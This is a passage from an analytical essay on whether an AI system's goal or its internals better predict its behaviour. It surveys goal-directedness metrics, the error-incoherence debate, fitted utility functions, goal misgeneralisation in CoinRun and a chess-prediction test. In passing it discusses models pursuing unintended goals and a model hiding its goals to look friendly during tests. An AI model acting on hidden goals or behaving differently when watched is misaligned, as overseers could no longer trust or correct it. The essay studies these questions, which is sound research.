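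In a second test the agent was always optimal, and the researchers enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four. MEG fell again, this time because an easier goal leaves more ways to succeed. The researchers then searched for the utility function that best predicted the agent, and MEG for that function stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a forecaster who thought it wanted only those squares would have predicted it better than one who knew its real objective.

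An agent's means can also look like its ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can influence next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, then some goal about tomorrow fits its behaviour at least as well as any goal about next week.

### Separating effort from ability

A low MEG can mean that an agent isn't pursuing the goal, or that it is trying and failing. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises this problem for behavioural measures in general. Its solution requires access to the agent's internals, because it involves training classifiers to decode the agent's plans and its beliefs about its surroundings from its activations, then checking whether its actions fit those beliefs.

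Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, use only behaviour. They define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its own abilities towards a given goal:

goal-directedness = (V − V_random) / (V_able − V_random)

V_able is the best expected result that an agent with the same abilities could achieve. The score is 1 minus the normalised regret, with regret measured against V_able instead of the result of the best possible policy.

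One of their tasks is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%. To estimate V_able, the researchers first record the model's errors when its only task is to estimate a block's height. They then simulate which blocks it would choose if it made errors of that size and always picked the two that seemed tallest. Suppose two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average, the simulated model reaches 17 cm, and the real one reaches 16.5 cm. The real model's score is (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75. The height a perfect builder would reach doesn't affect this score.

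Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. The tasks included arranging blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with random disruptions and distracting text. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro's output stated that it should probably measure each block several times, but it then measured each block once and built a poor pair of towers. Assuming the models would do as well as their abilities allowed would have overestimated how carefully they measured.

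A model's ability often did not match its goal-directedness. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was the whole task, but did no better than other models when they also had to choose the arrangement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash made mistakes on the larger task, but scored close to 1 on goal-directedness because they did about as well as their abilities allowed.

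The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of each model. The score doesn't show why a model did less than it could. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short or finish quickly. If so, a low score could mean that the model was pursuing several goals and the researchers had measured only one.

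### Whether the scores describe the system or the observer's model

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score such as MEG shows only how well a chosen formal model fits a system.

Part of the problem is that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs across a grid towards cheese may want that piece, any cheese, an end to its hunger, or just something yellow. All of these goals predict the same run.

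How well a goal fits behaviour also depends on the choice of model. If two mice compete for the cheese, one may move away from it as a bluff. Under a model with a single decision-maker, like the one behind MEG, the bluff would count as a failure to pursue the cheese. Game theorists have models in which each mouse reasons about the other, but the computation these models need grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

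Rajcic and Søgaard don't think looking inside a system can settle what its goal is, since systems with very different internals can pursue the same goal. To illustrate, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. But the research they criticise looks for goals in activations, so failing to find them in raw weights is weak evidence against it.

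MacDermott and colleagues had already conceded part of the objection. If a goal can refer to an agent's own actions, any agent that never randomises gets the maximum score, because its goal could be to do exactly what it does. They therefore think that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would reveal little. They advise measuring goals about other variables, and treating the score as the evidence those variables provide. A low score may only mean that the researchers left out the variable that the agent's goal concerns.

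Rajcic and Søgaard also discuss the reply that goals may be elusive in theory while the measures remain useful in practice. They are open to this, provided researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only in suitable settings. They prefer to watch how agents behave in realistic simulations, without assuming that the agents have goals.

The score's dependence on a chosen model isn't a serious problem for someone who only wants to predict a system. Once forecasters agree on which actions to predict and in which situations, anyone can check whose forecasts have the lower log loss. The ambiguity matters in new situations, where goals that fit the same past behaviour can predict different actions. For example, a mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that looks for yellow things behave identically until someone puts a yellow sponge on the grid. MEG covers only the situations tested,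 and MacDermott and colleagues suggest that researchers may have to intervene on a system, or understand its internals, to tell its real goals from others that happened to fit.

### How errors change as models grow

If capable systems fit their goals better, their remaining failures might look like the steady pursuit of a slightly wrong goal. They might also look like accidents that serve no goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to find out which is more common by giving models the same task about 30 times and splitting their error into two parts:

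error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of a model's average answer, and variance is how far its individual answers scatter around that average. The main measure is

error-incoherence = total variance / total error

where the totals are over a set of questions. A model that makes the same mistake every time has an error-incoherence of 0. If its average answer is right and all its error comes from scatter, the figure is 1.

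For example, suppose the right answer to a question is A, and in ten attempts a model answers A once and B nine times. If A is written as (1, 0) and B as (0, 1), the model's average answer is (0.1, 0.9). The squared bias is the squared distance between this average and the right answer, which is 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62. Each wrong attempt has a squared error of 2 and the right one has none, so the average squared error is 1.8. The variance is the remaining 0.18, and the error-incoherence is 0.18/1.8 = 0.1. The study's main results for multiple-choice questions use a version of this measure based on log loss.

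Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), real software problems, and questions about safety, such as whether the model would mind being shut down.

Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning, or the number of actions it took, on all of these tasks. Models reason for longer on harder questions, so to check whether difficulty explained the rise, the researchers split each model's attempts at the same question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were considerably less consistent.

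*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation. A short argument may support only one or two of the answers to a question, while a longer one can make more of them seem plausible. The pattern would then come from the questions rather than the models. A larger reasoning budget also didn't reproduce the pattern, and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

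The effect of model size on consistency depended on question difficulty. Hägele and colleagues grouped the general knowledge questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model spent on them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. Their errors became more consistent on the easiest questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the latter trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but larger Llama 3 models did not become less consistent on the hardest questions.

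Another experiment used small transformers trained to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. The networks had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters. After training, each network took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points. As network size increased, the average end point's distance from the true minimum shrank much faster than the scatter of the end points. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

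The variance in this experiment means something different from the variance in the others, because it came from the different starting points. The small networks always chose their most likely output, so repeating a run from the same starting point would have given the same result. Someone with a copy of the network could have predicted each end point exactly by running it, but someone who knew only the objective would have predicted the minimum every time and been slightly wrong.

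Averaging several answers makes a model's errors more consistent. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while the bias stayed the same. If a single answer has a squared bias of 0.1 and a variance of 0.3, its error-incoherence is 0.75. Averaging ten answers reduces the variance to 0.03 and the error-incoherence to 0.23. An agent that acts in the world usually can't average its attempts, because it can't undo an action and try again.

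The study also includes an earlier survey in which five people ranked 60 AI models, animals, people and institutions by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. This result is better evidence of how people use the two words than of how AI systems behave.

### What error-incoherence leaves out

Hägele and colleagues argue that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a goal nobody intended. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that the measure can't support this conclusion because it describes only how a model's errors divide between bias and variance, not how large they are. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent, although it would almost always do what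 it aimed to do. A broken model that gave the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM also points out that larger Gemma 3 models made more consistent errors on four of the five groups of general knowledge questions.

In a reply made on their behalf, Hägele and colleagues conceded that the word "coherence" had confused readers and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligent systems. The revised paper uses the narrower term "error-incoherence". They now describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, and call the result about long tasks their most robust finding.

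One commenter defended the study's relevance by arguing that a highly capable system with the wrong goal should fail in the same direction each time, because it would be able to achieve that goal, so inconsistent failures are some evidence that a system isn't like this. RobertM replied that a model hiding its goals could also look inconsistent but friendly during a test. Another commenter noted that the best strategy in many games is to randomise, so even a perfect player's actions would vary from one game to the next.

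There is also a problem with the calculation. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) shows that when each attempt gives a single answer, the log-loss version comes out at approximately

(1 − share of the commonest answer) / (1 − share of the right answer)

This measure equals 1 whenever the model's most common answer is right, no matter how rarely the model makes a mistake. The table compares it with the squared-error version for a question where all the wrong attempts give the same answer.

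| Right answers in ten attempts | Error-incoherence, squared error | Error-incoherence, log loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

On a question like this, both versions rise as the model gets better, so a higher figure may only mean that the model has started getting hard questions right. Over a whole set of questions, the measure can still fall if the remaining errors are mostly on questions the model consistently gets wrong. This may have happened with the easy questions. Mistakes in the answer key would have the same effect, because a model that always gave the true answer would seem consistently wrong.

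*An Investigation of Model Coherence* also recalculated the trends with model size. Error-incoherence was higher for the largest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models than for the smallest. But four alternative measures of inconsistency were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in every family.

Total error matters most to a forecaster who relies on the model's objective. If a model answers 99% of questions correctly, a forecaster who knows the right answers will predict 99% of its responses, whether its mistakes are consistent or random. The forecaster can improve on that by learning consistent mistakes from the model's past behaviour. But when mistakes come from random sampling, even someone with the model's weights can calculate only how likely each answer is, unless they also know the random numbers the program will use.

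### Whether larger models' preferences fit a utility function

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied choices that have no right answer. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and repeatedly asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The models had to answer A or B. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers into a probability that the model preferred one outcome to the other.

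They then looked for a utility function that would explain these probabilities. In their model, each outcome x has a utility that varies randomly around a mean μ(x) with a variance σ²(x), and the probability of preferring x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, for example, a model should choose the first outcome 84% of the time.

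The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models did so in fewer than 1%. When the options were gambles, larger models assigned each gamble a utility closer to the average utility of its possible results, which is the value the standard theory of rational choice requires.

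The fit was much weaker when the models could answer freely. Mazeika and colleagues asked questions such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum, and checked whether it chose the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models chose that option just over 60% of the time.

These results are only indirect evidence about objective-based prediction, because nobody knew the goal in advance. The researchers estimated two numbers for each of 500 outcomes from the model's own choices, which is behaviour-trained prediction in the form of a utility function. Some of the fitted values would have surprised anyone who reasoned from the developers' intentions. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny this preference if asked directly.

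Rajcic and Søgaard's objection applies here too, since the result depends on the format the researchers chose. The models couldn't decline to choose or answer that they had no preference. If a model always answered A, combining the two orders would give a probability of 50%, and the method would record the model as indifferent instead of confused. Part of the improvement with size may also come from larger models understanding the questions better, which would make their answers less random even if they had no stable values.

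### How both results can hold

Hägele and colleagues found that larger models make less coherent errors on hard tasks with known answers, while Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models state more coherent preferences. Both can be true, just as a chess player can consistently want to win and still blunder in a different way in every game.

The two measures also have different denominators. Error-incoherence is variance divided by the sum of squared bias and variance. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.20 on some task, and a larger one has 0.05 and 0.10. Error-incoherence rises from 0.40 to 0.67, although the larger model's variance is half as large. Mazeika and colleagues measured the share of all tested choices that the utility function predicted, and on a measure like that the larger model would look more consistent.

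Response length could also matter. The preference questions asked for a single letter, while the models in the other study often reasoned at length, and their errors were least consistent when they did.

The distinction between tasks and preferences doesn't account for all the results, because Hägele and colleagues also asked about preferences. In one of their most extreme examples, they repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4 the same question about being disconnected, and it switched between two answers almost every time. Mazeika and colleagues' method would turn such a split into two nearly equal utilities. The fitted function would correctly predict that each answer was about equally likely, but a forecaster using it couldn't tell which answer Claude would give next.

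## The argument for a crossover point, premise by premise

The evidence on whether capable systems fit their goals better is mixed, so it doesn't establish a crossover point. The case for one needs an argument with five premises:

1. More capable systems act closer to optimally.
2. The goal determines the optimal action.
3. The forecaster knows the goal.
4. The forecaster can work out which action serves the goal best.
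5. As systems become more capable, mechanism-based prediction doesn't improve as fast as objective-based prediction.

If the first four premises were completely true, objective-based prediction would approach perfect accuracy as systems improved, and under the fifth, mechanism-based prediction would lag behind. The argument also requires mechanism-based prediction to be more accurate for weaker systems, since otherwise there would be no crossover.

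### Capability and optimal action

The first premise is true almost by definition if capability means success at one objective, because regret then falls as capability rises. But people usually judge a language model by its results on standard tests, such as those in mathematics and programming, and a model that does better on those can do worse at a simple task they don't cover.

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) had language models play a game in which two players, Alice and Bob, share a score. Alice sees either a cat or a dog. She can turn a light on or leave it off, which doesn't affect the score, or remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal too, which loses 5 points. She can also end the game and gain 1 point. Otherwise, Bob either guesses the animal, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or passes and gains half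 a point.

If the players had agreed that the light means "cat", signalling would earn 10 points. Without an agreement, Bob has an even chance of reading the light correctly, so guessing earns nothing on average. The best plan with an unknown partner is to remove the wall and collect 5 points.

Two fairly small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually did this. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which has about a trillion parameters, turned the light on whichever animal it saw. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed it much less often. More reasoning helped Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 but made some smaller models worse. The most capable models therefore did not play best.

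The premise is more plausible if "capable" means capable at a particular task, in situations like those where the system learned it. A crossover point would then be a level of skill at that task, so a model could be above the crossover point for programming and below the one for this game.

### Ties between good actions

Even a perfect player can be unpredictable if several actions are equally good. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) describe two strangers who each choose one of ten levers and get a point if their choices match. Someone who knows exactly what the players want can guess a player's lever correctly only one time in ten. The log loss is ln 10, or 2.30 nats, the same as for someone who knows nothing about the players.

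If one of the levers pays 0.9 points instead of 1, it becomes the best choice for strangers, because it is the only lever both can single out. If they each picked one of the other nine at random, they would earn 0.11 points on average.

AI agents that trained by playing with copies of themselves each settled on a lever that pays 1, never the 0.9 lever. They earned the full reward in training, but agents from separate training runs failed to coordinate with one another. Hu and colleagues then used a training method that randomly relabels the game for each player, so that the players can't rely on a private convention. Those agents chose the 0.9 lever. To predict an agent's choice, a forecaster would therefore need to know both its goal and whether it had learned to play with copies of itself or with strangers.

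The game with the light has the same problem. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" to mean a cat, while GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took "on" to mean a dog. Hayler and colleagues also found that translating the rules into German, or calling the signals red and blue, changed how often models removed the wall, although neither change affected the payoffs. A forecaster who reasons only from the goal could not anticipate these effects.

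*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) interprets a system as trying to make some success happen at least once, given certain beliefs about its surroundings. It proves that a goal and a set of beliefs can single out one behaviour as optimal only if that behaviour is deterministic. If a system randomises, any goal and beliefs that make its behaviour optimal also make some other behaviour optimal. Limits on memory can create exceptions, because an agent that forgets sometimes does best by randomising.

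The usual reply is to predict that the system will choose one of the good actions, without saying which. This is enough if the forecaster cares only about the result. But actions that serve the goal equally well can differ in other ways that matter to people. For example, two delivery routes may take the same time, but only one goes past a school.

### Goals that fit training equally well

The third premise, that the forecaster knows the goal, is doubtful for systems that learn. Developers know which behaviour they rewarded, but several goals may fit that behaviour equally well. *Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when a system remains competent in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal.

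The standard example is CoinRun, a simple video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to run through levels, avoiding enemies and obstacles, to reach a coin. The coin was the only reward and was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" predicted the same behaviour throughout training. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

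An agent's score can hide this failure. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin on the right still collected it in 59.13% of test levels, but probably often only because the coin was in its path. A baseline agent collected the coin in 55.50% of levels, and the trained agent's small advantage could come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

The agent might have been trying to reach the wall at the end of each level, rather than to go right or get the coin. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there.

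This test also showed how mechanism-based prediction can go wrong. The agent's training method uses a second component, the critic, to estimate how much reward will follow from each situation. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and the coin made no discernible difference to it. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have wrongly expected the agent to stop at the wall.

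A forecaster who knows the training levels in detail can predict better than one who knows only the reward. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere in the level.

It can still be hard to guess which goal a system has learned. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had mostly learned to follow colour instead of shape. They rewarded a third agent for opening chests with keys, and trained it in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When they tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it could never use.

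Watching a system for longer doesn't necessarily settle what its goal is. McGregor and colleagues prove that every system, however it behaves, fits at least one combination of goals and beliefs, and usually many. Some of these are trivial. For example, a goal that any action would satisfy fits every system, so it can't help predict what a system will do.

### Forecasters weaker than the system

The fourth premise requires the forecaster to find the best action, so the forecaster must be as good at the task as the system or have a program that is. The forecaster must also know what information the system has. In Dennett's chess example, this may include the fact that the system's opponent cannot see four moves ahead.

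A weaker forecaster can still predict results, but only those the system is trying to achieve. The visitor riding to the airport in *Belief in Intelligence* can be confident of arriving, but that confidence doesn't extend to whether the friend driving will break the speed limit. An overseer has the same problem predicting an AI system's side effects, and making the system more competent at its task doesn't help.

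### Running an exact copy

Dennett based his version of the fifth premise on the complexity of chess computers. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) makes a similar point about the neural network that suggests moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

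But anyone with the system's weights and code can predict what it will do without understanding them, by running a second copy on the same input. This is mechanism-based prediction, and it works equally well however capable the system is. It is the most serious objection to the whole argument, because objective-based prediction can at best equal it.

A copy can predict everything about the system except the system's own randomness. Dennett noted in 1971 that tracing a computer's physical workings would fail to predict its behavior if someone had built in a device that amplified quantum effects. For a language model that samples its answers, a copy gives the exact probabilities, and no forecaster can do better without knowing the random numbers.

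Reproducing a language model's output can be difficult even when the model always picks the most probable token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that computers round their results, so the order of additions matters. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A server handles many users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which it adds numbers, so one user's answer can depend on how busy the server is.

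A forum post titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which 1,000 runs of the same request produced 80 different outputs. After engineers stopped the number of requests from affecting the order of additions, all 1,000 outputs were the same. An exact copy therefore has to include how the server does its arithmetic, as well as the weights.

If a forecaster has a good enough copy of the system, predicting from its mechanism is always at least as accurate as predicting from its goal. As the example of Dennett's Martian suggested, a crossover point can exist only for a forecaster with limited computation, access or understanding.

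Defenders of the argument can reply that all real overseers are limited in these ways. A customer or a regulator may not have the weights. Running a copy takes as much computation as running the original, so checking every action in advance would double the computation and delay each action. The copy also needs the same input, which for an agent that works for days includes every web page it will read and every reply it will get. The overseer would have to predict all of these. A copy may also produce a long computer program, and the overseer would still have to work out what the program would do.

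This reply is convincing for long tasks in the outside world. It is much weaker for a developer who wants to know how a model will answer a particular question, because the developer can ask the model before releasing it.

### Whether a shortcut exists

A forecaster who can't run a full copy of a system needs a shorter calculation that gives the same answer. Some systems allow this. In an example from *Belief in Intelligence*, a coin starts with heads showing and turns over once a minute. Anyone can work out, without imagining each turn, that it will show heads after a hundred minutes.

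A system is *computationally irreducible* if there is no shortcut for predicting its later states. To find its state after a million steps, a forecaster has to calculate all million steps. If an AI system were irreducible, predicting its exact behaviour from its mechanism would take at least as much computation as running it.

Irreducibility applies to every method of prediction, so it doesn't favor predicting from the goal. If a quick calculation from the goal reliably gave the system's exact actions, that calculation would be a shortcut, and the system wouldn't be irreducible. A forecaster with less computing power than the system can at best predict its actions in less detail.

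In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld found that such predictions are sometimes possible for cellular automata. The automata they studied are rows of cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value based on its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules. The researchers grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, threw away some of the detail, and looked for a rule that would predict the blocks exactly.

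They succeeded for 240 of the 256 rules. Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. But if each block of three cells counts as 1 when all three are 1 and as 0 otherwise, the blocks follow a much simpler rule, whose long-run behaviour is easy to work out.

A prediction of this kind can also be correct but nearly useless. Rule 110 is the only one of the 256 elementary cellular automata that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew to be irreducible. One of their simplified versions of it predicts only that the pattern 01010 will never appear after the initial state.

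They found no simplification for the other 16 rules, including rule 30, and didn't know whether a larger search would have found one. A longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, argues that almost all cellular automata become simple at a large enough scale. But *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) notes that even for very simple systems, nobody knows whether shortcuts exist or how to find them systematically.

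These results show that a forecaster who settles for a coarser prediction can't freely choose which one to make, though they don't show that any neural network is irreducible. A goal is useful to a forecaster with little computing power when it describes the system at a level of detail that is both predictable and worth knowing about.

### A model with ten actions

A toy model shows how these objections affect the crossover point. A system has ten possible actions, one of which is best. It chooses the best action with probability 1 − e and otherwise slips, choosing one of the other nine. More capable systems have a lower e. The slips look random to anyone who knows only the goal, but the system's internals determine them.

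The goal-based forecaster knows the best action and the value of e, so gives the best action a probability of 1 − e and each of the others e/9. Orseau and colleagues use the same rule for an imperfect agent. The expected log loss is

loss = −(1 − e) · ln(1 − e) − e · ln(e/9)

The mechanistic forecaster uses the system's internals to predict its action and is correct 80% of the time, whatever the value of e. Its errors are spread evenly over the other nine actions. Its loss is given by the same formula, with 0.2 in place of e.

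| Slip rate e | Goal-based loss (nats) | Mechanistic loss (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 1.55 | 0.94 |
| 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.94 |

The lines cross at e = 0.2. Below that slip rate, the goal is the better guide.

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The goal-based forecaster predicts better only when the slip rate is below the figure in the second column.

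| Change to the model | Lines cross at e = |
| --- | --- |
| No change | 0.20 |
| Mechanistic forecaster is right 60% of the time | 0.40 |
| Mechanistic forecaster is right 95% of the time | 0.05 |
| Mechanistic forecaster runs an exact copy | never |
| Goal-based forecaster finds the best action 90% of the time | 0.11 |
| Goal-based forecaster finds the best action 70% of the time | never |
| Two actions are equally good | 0.045 |
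| Three actions are equally good | never |
| Two goals are equally likely and recommend different actions | 0.05 |
| Three goals are equally likely and recommend different actions | never |

A larger budget for studying the internals moves the crossover point to a lower slip rate, so the system has to be more capable before its goal predicts it better than its internals do. If the goal-based forecaster finds the best action only 70% of the time, it will be wrong about even a perfect system in 30% of cases, compared with 20% for the mechanistic forecaster.

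With three equally good actions, the goal-based loss for predicting the exact action can't fall below ln 3, or 1.10 nats, however capable the system is. The loss can be lower when predicting only whether the system will choose one of the three. At e = 0.05, that loss is 0.20 nats, compared with 1.34 for the exact action.

The crossover also depends on the mechanistic forecaster staying at 80%. If the methods for studying internals improve along with the systems, so that this forecaster always misses half as often as the system slips, it predicts better than the goal-based forecaster at every slip rate above zero. But if the slips are truly random, nothing in the internals can predict them, so no mechanistic forecaster could reach 0.94 nats at e = 0.4, and the goal-based forecaster would never do worse than the mechanistic one.

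The table assumes that forecasters know when they are unsure of the goal. A forecaster who is certain of the wrong goal does worse as the system gets more capable. When the true goal and the supposed one recommend different actions, the forecaster's average loss rises from 4.5 nats at e = 0.1 to 6.8 at e = 0.01, because the forecaster leaves less probability for other actions. At e = 0.01, the mechanistic forecaster predicts better overall if the two goals disagree in more than about 13% of situations. The forecaster who is certain of the wrong goal might still have an excellent record in training, where the goals never disagreed.

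### A boundary instead of a threshold

The argument therefore supports a boundary that depends on what the forecaster wants to predict, which situations come up, and how much computation, access and understanding the forecaster has. No single level of capability marks the point above which the goal is the better guide. Dennett also treated the choice as a practical one. He thought someone playing against a chess computer should reason from the computer's goals, someone redesigning it should look at its program, and someone repairing it should look at its physical parts.

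A system can also cross the boundary twice. Suppose its slip rate falls from 0.3 to 0.1 and then to 0.01, but people give each new version harder problems, so the goal-based forecaster finds the best action 100%, then 95%, then 75% of the time. The forecaster's accuracy is 70% for the first version, 86% for the second and 74% for the third. A mechanistic forecaster who is right 80% of the time for every version is ahead at first, then behind, then ahead again.

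Orseau and colleagues used two methods to predict the moves of a shape on a small grid with four coloured balloons. In the first, they assumed that the shape was heading for a balloon and made occasional mistakes. In the second, they assumed that it only reacted to its last move and whatever was in front of it, and the method learned those reactions from the path itself. The second method is behaviour-trained prediction. The table gives each method's total log loss over each path.

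| Path | Reaction-based loss (nats) | Goal-based loss (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The goal gave the better forecast even for a path nearly twice as long as necessary, because the simple reactions explained that path even less well. A system doesn't have to be close to optimal for its goal to predict its behavior better than the alternative does, as long as the alternative predicts poorly enough.

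### Starting from the goal and correcting for known limits

Forecasters can combine methods. In *hybrid prediction*, they start with what would best serve the system's goal, then correct for what they know about its limits. For example, Dennett noted that people start with a high opinion of a chess computer's rationality and lower it wherever they see flaws in its play.

In the ten-action model, a forecaster who knows where slips tend to happen can predict better, even without knowing which wrong action the system will choose. Suppose the system slips 10% of the time overall, but 90% of its slips occur in a recognisable 15% of situations, such as those that require looking further ahead than the system can. The forecaster then expects a slip rate of 60% in those situations and about 1% elsewhere, which reduces the average loss from 0.54 nats to 0.38.

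A forecaster who has both the goal and the mechanistic forecast can combine them with Bayes' rule. At e = 0.2, where each has a loss of 0.94 on its own, the combination has a loss of 0.45 if the mechanistic forecaster's misses are unrelated to the goal. At e = 0.4 the combined loss is 0.68, and at e = 0.01 it is 0.05, only slightly better than the goal alone. As the system improves, the forecaster should gradually give the goal more weight, but there is no point at which the forecaster should switch from one method to the other.

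Allowing for a change of goal can also improve a forecast. One path that Orseau and colleagues studied headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. A forecast that assumed a single goal had a loss of 92.1 nats, worse than the 64.5 for a forecast that assumed simple reactions. Letting the goal change along the way reduced the loss to 30.3.

Considering many possible goals also protects a forecast against goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues applied the same comparison to a shape that kept going to the place where its target had been in training. A forecast that treated every square as a possible goal had a loss of 14.1 nats, compared with 30 for a forecast based on simple reactions. The goal-based forecast did slightly worse for a shape that got stuck when it started from a new place, with a loss of 72 nats compared with 69.

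These forecasts relied on a goal inferred from the path they were predicting. A forecaster who needs to know the goal beforehand has to test the system in situations where the possible goals would lead to different actions. Suppose a forecaster thinks a CoinRun agent's goal is equally likely to be reaching the coin or reaching the end of the level, and that the agent would act on either goal 90% of the time. If the agent runs past a coin in the middle of a level, the odds become nine to one that its goal is to reach the end. Watching it finish a thousand levels with the coin at the end would leave the odds even.

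## A test on chess moves: best-move engines against models trained on behaviour

Human chess games offer a fairly direct test of whether a player's goal predicts their moves better the stronger they are. Players range from beginners to world champions, ratings measure their strength, and nearly all want to win. Websites have recorded billions of their moves. A forecaster who relies on the goal can use a strong engine to find the best move and predict that the player will choose it. A forecaster who relies on behaviour can train a neural network on other people's games and predict the move it gives the highest probability.

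The comparison leaves out mechanism-based prediction, because nobody can trace a player's choice of move through the brain. The comparison can show how goal-based prediction changes with skill and whether it ever becomes more accurate than behaviour-trained prediction, but not whether a goal predicts better than internals do.

### Stockfish, Leela and Maia

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, ran this test on games from Lichess. They made nine test sets, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1999. Each set came from 10,000 games between two players in the same band. They left out very fast games, moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock, and each side's first five moves, which many players know by heart. That left about 500,000 positions per set.

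The goal-based forecasts came from 15 versions of Stockfish, which searched to depths of 1 to 15 (a depth of 15 means looking about 15 single moves ahead), and eight versions of Leela from different stages of its training. The behaviour-trained forecaster was Maia, a family of nine networks based on Leela's design. Each network was trained to predict the next move on 12 million human games at one rating level.

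The table shows which players' moves each forecaster predicted best. Leela's ratings are on an internal scale, so they aren't comparable with the players' ratings.

| Forecaster | Most accurate for players rated about | Accuracy for those players |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 1900 | 39.1% |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 1900 | 35.4% |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 1900 | 41.1% |
| Leela 1000 | 1100 | 26.3% |
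| Leela 2700 | 1400 | 40.2% |
| Leela 3200 | 1900 | 46.0% |
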